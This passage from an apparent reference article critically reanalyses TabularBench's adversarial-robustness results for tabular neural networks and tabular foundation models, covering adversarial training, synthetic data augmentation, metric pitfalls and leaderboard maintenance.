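| RLN | 94.0 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
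| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → collapsed | 0.4 → collapsed | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → collapsed |

STG's score on the intensive-care data is 63.8%, but a copying error in the benchmark's main table gives it as 50.3%. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reran the attack on the same trained networks and got 63.6%, which confirms the error. With the corrected score, adversarial training lowers STG's result on these data by almost 19 points instead of five.

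Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases, but it did not do so for STG on three datasets. Such exceptions are rare. Excluding TabNet, the results for the loan, phishing and intensive-care data include 84 pairs of networks that differ only in whether the training was adversarial. Two pairs contain a collapsed model, and adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 76 of the other 82 (this reference's count).

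Four of the six failures are STG networks and two are VIME networks. After adversarial training, all six identified fewer critical rows even before the attack, but their overall accuracy was higher. The share of good loans flagged by the loan STG fell from about 36% to 6%, and the share of survivors flagged by the intensive-care STG fell from 22% to 10%. These networks flagged fewer rows overall, which sharply lowers a score that counts only the critical class. On unaltered intensive-care records, the adversarially trained STG has the highest MCC of all 70 networks.

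The later paper reports scores for CAPGD alone and for the full suite. These also help show whether adversarial training protects only against gradient attacks, which the combined scores left unclear.

| Adversarially trained network | After CAPGD (%) | After the full suite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 81.3 | 52.3 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 81.0 | 52.9 |
| Phishing, VIME | 78.8 | 67.8 |
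| Phishing, STG | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| Loans, RLN | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 70.5 | 69.9 |

On the phishing data, RLN and TabTransformer, which look well defended against gradient attacks, lose another 28 or 29 points to the genetic search, so part of what they learned evidently helps only against gradient attacks. On the loan data, the genetic search takes away almost no further points. This is more encouraging, though 100 generations may be too few against a defended loan model.

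### Which network is the most robust

With ordinary training, STG ranks first on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data and ties for first on botnet traffic, which is the most consistent pattern in the rankings. STG also passes a check that a random forest failed earlier. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested STG on adversarial examples made against eight other models. On the loan data, STG scored at least 59.8% against every set, compared with 52.6% when CAA attacked it directly. It scored at least 81.3% on phishing, compared with 56.9% under direct attack, and at least 70.1% on intensive care, compared with 63.6%.

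A plausible reason is that STG's gates shut out many features, so the attacker has fewer ways to influence the output. If the open gates belong to features the attacker can't change, such as a site's page rank, the attacker can do little to change it. Simonetto and colleagues don't test this, but counting the open gates on mutable features would be an easy way to do so.

The order changes after adversarial training. TabTransformer leads on loans, and RLN leads on botnet traffic and intensive care. TabNet is nominally first on phishing, just ahead of STG, but it raises many false alarms. It is hard to recommend for the other three datasets, where adversarial training produced no usable TabNet model, whichever artificial rows were used.

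The scores themselves seem stable. In the later rerun, all 15 ordinary networks on the three shared datasets came within 2.4 points of their original scores, and the adversarially trained ones came within four. But mostly the same people ran it, using the same trained networks, so it doesn't show how a freshly trained STG would score.

### Do artificial rows help?

Simonetto and colleagues correctly say that no kind of artificial row is best for every combination of dataset and network. They also say that Cutmix is often the best, in 7 of the 20 combinations, but this doesn't match their own detailed results.

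The table shows which artificial rows gave the highest robust accuracy under adversarial training. It counts a model only if its MCC is at least half of the best on that dataset, which removes the models that flag nearly everything. (The selection is this reference's own.)

| Network | Botnet | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | four-way tie, 95.3% | CTGAN, 78.5% | CTGAN, 66.0% | CTGAN, 68.1% |
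| RLN | TableGAN, 97.5% | TVAE, 64.3% | GOGGLE, 66.1% | TVAE, 71.1% |
| VIME | WGAN, 95.2% | CTGAN, 76.8% | GOGGLE, 73.7% | TVAE, 61.8% |
| STG | WGAN, 95.3% | CTGAN, 81.2% | none, 90.0% | CTGAN, 73.8% |
| TabNet | no usable model | no usable model | none, 91.8% | no usable model |

CTGAN wins six times and TVAE three. Cutmix never wins outright and shares first place only in the four-way tie on botnet traffic. In the 17 cases where adversarial training gave a usable network, Cutmix beat plain adversarial training in 5 and did worse in 11. On the intensive-care data, Cutmix made all four networks less robust. It isn't clear where the number 7 comes from. The plot cited for the claim doesn't list CTGAN in its legend, but leaving CTGAN out would give Cutmix only one outright win.

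CTGAN is risky, since it also produced an unusable model in 5 of the same 17 cases. Its wins on the loan data are due largely to how the benchmark scores models. Rows from CTGAN make the loan networks flag more applicants, both good and bad. A crude correction, averaging robust accuracy with accuracy on the good loans, puts TVAE slightly ahead.

| Loan model, adversarial training | Robust (%) | Good loans flagged (%) | Average of robust accuracy and accuracy on good loans (%) |
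|---|---|---|---|
| STG, CTGAN rows | 81.2 | 58 | 62 |
| TabTransformer, CTGAN rows | 78.5 | 54 | 62 |
| VIME, CTGAN rows | 76.8 | 53 | 62 |
| STG, TVAE rows | 67.8 | 39 | 64 |
| VIME, TVAE rows | 66.1 | 39 | 64 |

With only one training run per model, a two-point lead is too small to show that TVAE is better. But STG with CTGAN rows no longer has its 13-point lead over STG with TVAE rows. Adding artificial rows to adversarial training has a clearer benefit for VIME, whose average rises from 38% to at least 62% with either generator.

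Simonetto and colleagues also call CTGAN the best augmentation for clean performance on every dataset, but that result again depends on a clean score that counts only the critical class. Measured by AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, artificial rows of any kind improved an ordinarily trained network in only one of 15 cases on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data, and by only 0.001. The only good reason to add artificial rows to these datasets is therefore to improve robustness.

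Artificial rows are no substitute for adversarial training either. Among phishing networks of the same design, ordinary training never beat adversarial training with GOGGLE rows. It did so once with CTGAN rows, for the TabNet that flags 60% of legitimate sites. The paper nevertheless gives phishing networks trained with either kind of row as examples where ordinary training won. Without adversarial training, artificial rows can even reduce robustness. GOGGLE rows lowered the phishing TabTransformer's score from 8.9% to 4.9%, and Cutmix rows lowered it to 1.8%.

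### Does a good clean score predict a good robust score?

Clean and robust accuracy are almost unrelated after ordinary training but correlate strongly after adversarial training. For the loan models, the correlation coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.76, and Simonetto and colleagues present this as one of their main findings. The finding would be useful if it meant that a developer could pick a robust model by its clean accuracy, without running an attack.

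Most of the rise in correlation follows from how robust accuracy is calculated: it is the clean score times the share of correct answers that survive the attack. Suppose three models have clean scores of 40, 60 and 80%, and the attack overturns 5% of each model's correct answers. Their robust scores are 38, 57 and 76%, and the correlation is 1, although the attack was equally effective against all three. Before adversarial training, the attack overturned nearly every correct answer of most loan networks, so their robust scores were near zero whatever their clean scores were. After adversarial training, it overturned few, so their robust scores had to be close to their clean scores.

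A fairer test is whether models with higher clean scores lose a smaller share of their correct answers under attack. The published coefficient of 0.76 can be reproduced from the 29 loan models left after dropping the six TabNets with an MCC of exactly zero. Across these models, the correlation between the clean score and the share of correct answers kept is −0.01 (this reference's calculation).

Failed models inflate the coefficient too. Two of the 29 loan models have clean scores below 16%, and leaving them out lowers the coefficient from 0.76 to 0.56. On the phishing data, including one TabNet that catches 0.8% of phishing addresses raises it from 0.47 to 0.70.

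A model's performance before an attack is a weak guide to its performance under attack. RLN with GOGGLE rows and VIME with TVAE rows both detect 67.8% of defaulted loans before the attack. Under attack, RLN detects 32.0% and VIME 66.1%.

### Models the ranking leaves out

The ranking has no tree models such as XGBoost and no model newer than TabNet, and the field has changed since. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, they found that gradient-boosted trees were still strong, neural networks had caught up when given more time and combined into ensembles, and foundation models did best on smaller datasets.

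A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained once on a huge number of synthetic tables. TabPFN was trained on millions, according to *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), which studies the model's robustness to noise rather than to attacks. For a new task, the user gives the model the labelled training rows as context, along with the row to classify, and it predicts that row's class without further training.

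*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA at the standard distance of 0.5. The attacker knows the weights and the context. The models accept at most 500 features, which ruled out the botnet and malware data. The experiments gave them at most 10,000 context rows, a small fraction of the loan data. The paper also attacked XGBoost and a random forest, and no model had a defence. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on the critical class before and after the attack.

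| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG, the most robust network | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| Median of the five networks | 67.5 → 2.8 | 93.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 50.3 |

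The foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than STG, but the paper's conclusion that they are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models generally does not hold on every dataset. Both foundation models beat the median network on the loan and phishing data, and they fall well below it only on the intensive-care data. XGBoost, which many banks use, is about as fragile as the foundation models.

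Several of these scores are probably too high. On the phishing data, the robust accuracy of both foundation models more than halved when the genetic search went from 50 to 200 generations, so the standard 100 generations miss some adversarial examples. Examples made against a different model also sometimes worked better than a direct attack. Those made against RLN reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5% on phishing, and those made against VIME reduced the random forest's accuracy on loans to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack.

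TabICL's results also show how misleading it can be to test with a gradient attack alone. The model still caught 82.9% of phishing addresses after the gradient attack CAPGD, more than any undefended network, but only 20.2% after the genetic search.

An attacker can do damage without the full context. Someone running their own copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context could make examples that lowered the target's score to 36.9% on the intensive-care data, close to the 30.8% achieved with the exact context. The loan model was better protected against the attacker with a tenth of the context, keeping 46.0%, but it fell to 9.2% when the attacker had all of it.

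Two newer papers add results on other data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, and compares each attack with random noise of the same size. A model that fails under random noise is fragile even without an attacker, so the gap between attack and noise measures how much the attacker's search adds. At a perturbation limit of 0.30, the largest average gap was 0.385 on one dataset, for XGBoost, and 0.543 on the other, for TabPFN-2.5, so neither the foundation models nor XGBoost are clearly safer. TabularBench would benefit from a similar noise column.

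The same paper describes a risk that evasion scores don't measure. Because a foundation model takes its training rows as input at prediction time, someone who can add rows to the context can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Tampering with 0.5% of the context gave these backdoors an average success rate of at least 95.9%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight manipulations, including poisoned rows and monotone transformations of the features. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, though for one of them the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. This is mostly because TabPFN already led by 0.026 on clean data. Under the manipulations, its lead ranged from 0.014 to 0.046. The study doesn't test an attacker who searches for a valid row that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't contradict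 the poor results under CAA.

### Hardening a foundation model

Adversarial training normally changes a network's weights. A foundation model offers a second option, which is to change its context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tries both. Its context method works like this:

1. Split the context rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows of one part while the model uses the other four as context.
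3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original labels.
4. Move on to the next part, and repeat the whole cycle up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so no row drifts more than 0.3 from its original.

The weights never change. The table gives robust accuracy under the full suite, in per cent.

| Model, data | No defence | Weights tuned with CAA | Context altered with CAPGD | Context altered with CAA |
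|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

Altering the context with CAA works much better than tuning the weights, and it only slightly reduces performance on clean data. The hardened TabICL flags only about 6% of legitimate sites. Averaging its roughly 94% accuracy on those sites with its robust accuracy gives 85%, level with the best phishing networks in TabularBench (this reference's calculation). On loans and intensive care, though, the best adversarially trained networks remain well ahead, at 69.9% and 66.6%.

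The phishing results for TabPFNv2 are a reason to treat all of these numbers with caution. Altering the context with CAPGD raised the model's score against CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%. Against the full suite, the same defence raised it only from 25.2% to 25.9%, so the model had learned to resist almost nothing besides CAPGD. The defence in the last column was both trained and tested with CAA, so its 69.4% could be inflated in the same way. Testing it against an attack outside CAA would settle this. CaFA was considered, but according to the paper, its rule-mining step can't handle as many constraints as these datasets have.

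### How the leaderboard is kept up

Simonetto and colleagues promise regular updates and invite new models, datasets and attacks through the project's GitHub page. The latest dated view of the leaderboard in their paper is from 12 June 2024. The foundation-model paper, from a year later, is the clearest example of work that builds on the benchmark. It reuses three datasets, the trained networks and the attack, and fills the two most obvious gaps in the ranking. But it comes from the same group, and its replication package is stored separately on figshare. Neither paper mentions a model submitted by an outside team. It is therefore unclear how active the leaderboard is today, and a reader should check the date of its latest entry before calling any model the current best.

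TabArena's standing team of maintainers and its version numbers, beginning with v0.1, are worth copying. Named maintainers are responsible for checking submissions and correcting errors such as the copied STG score. A paper can use the version number to identify exactly which datasets, models and settings its figures refer to.

Versions matter even more for a robustness leaderboard than for an ordinary one, because a better attack can lower every score without any model having changed. If TabularBench added an attack to its suite, as its design allows, a network's old score of 58% and new score of 50% would both be correct for their versions, but a table that mixed the two versions would rank models partly by when they were tested. The maintainers would have to run the new suite on every listed model, which should be feasible for every dataset except perhaps Malware, where the attack is much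 slower.
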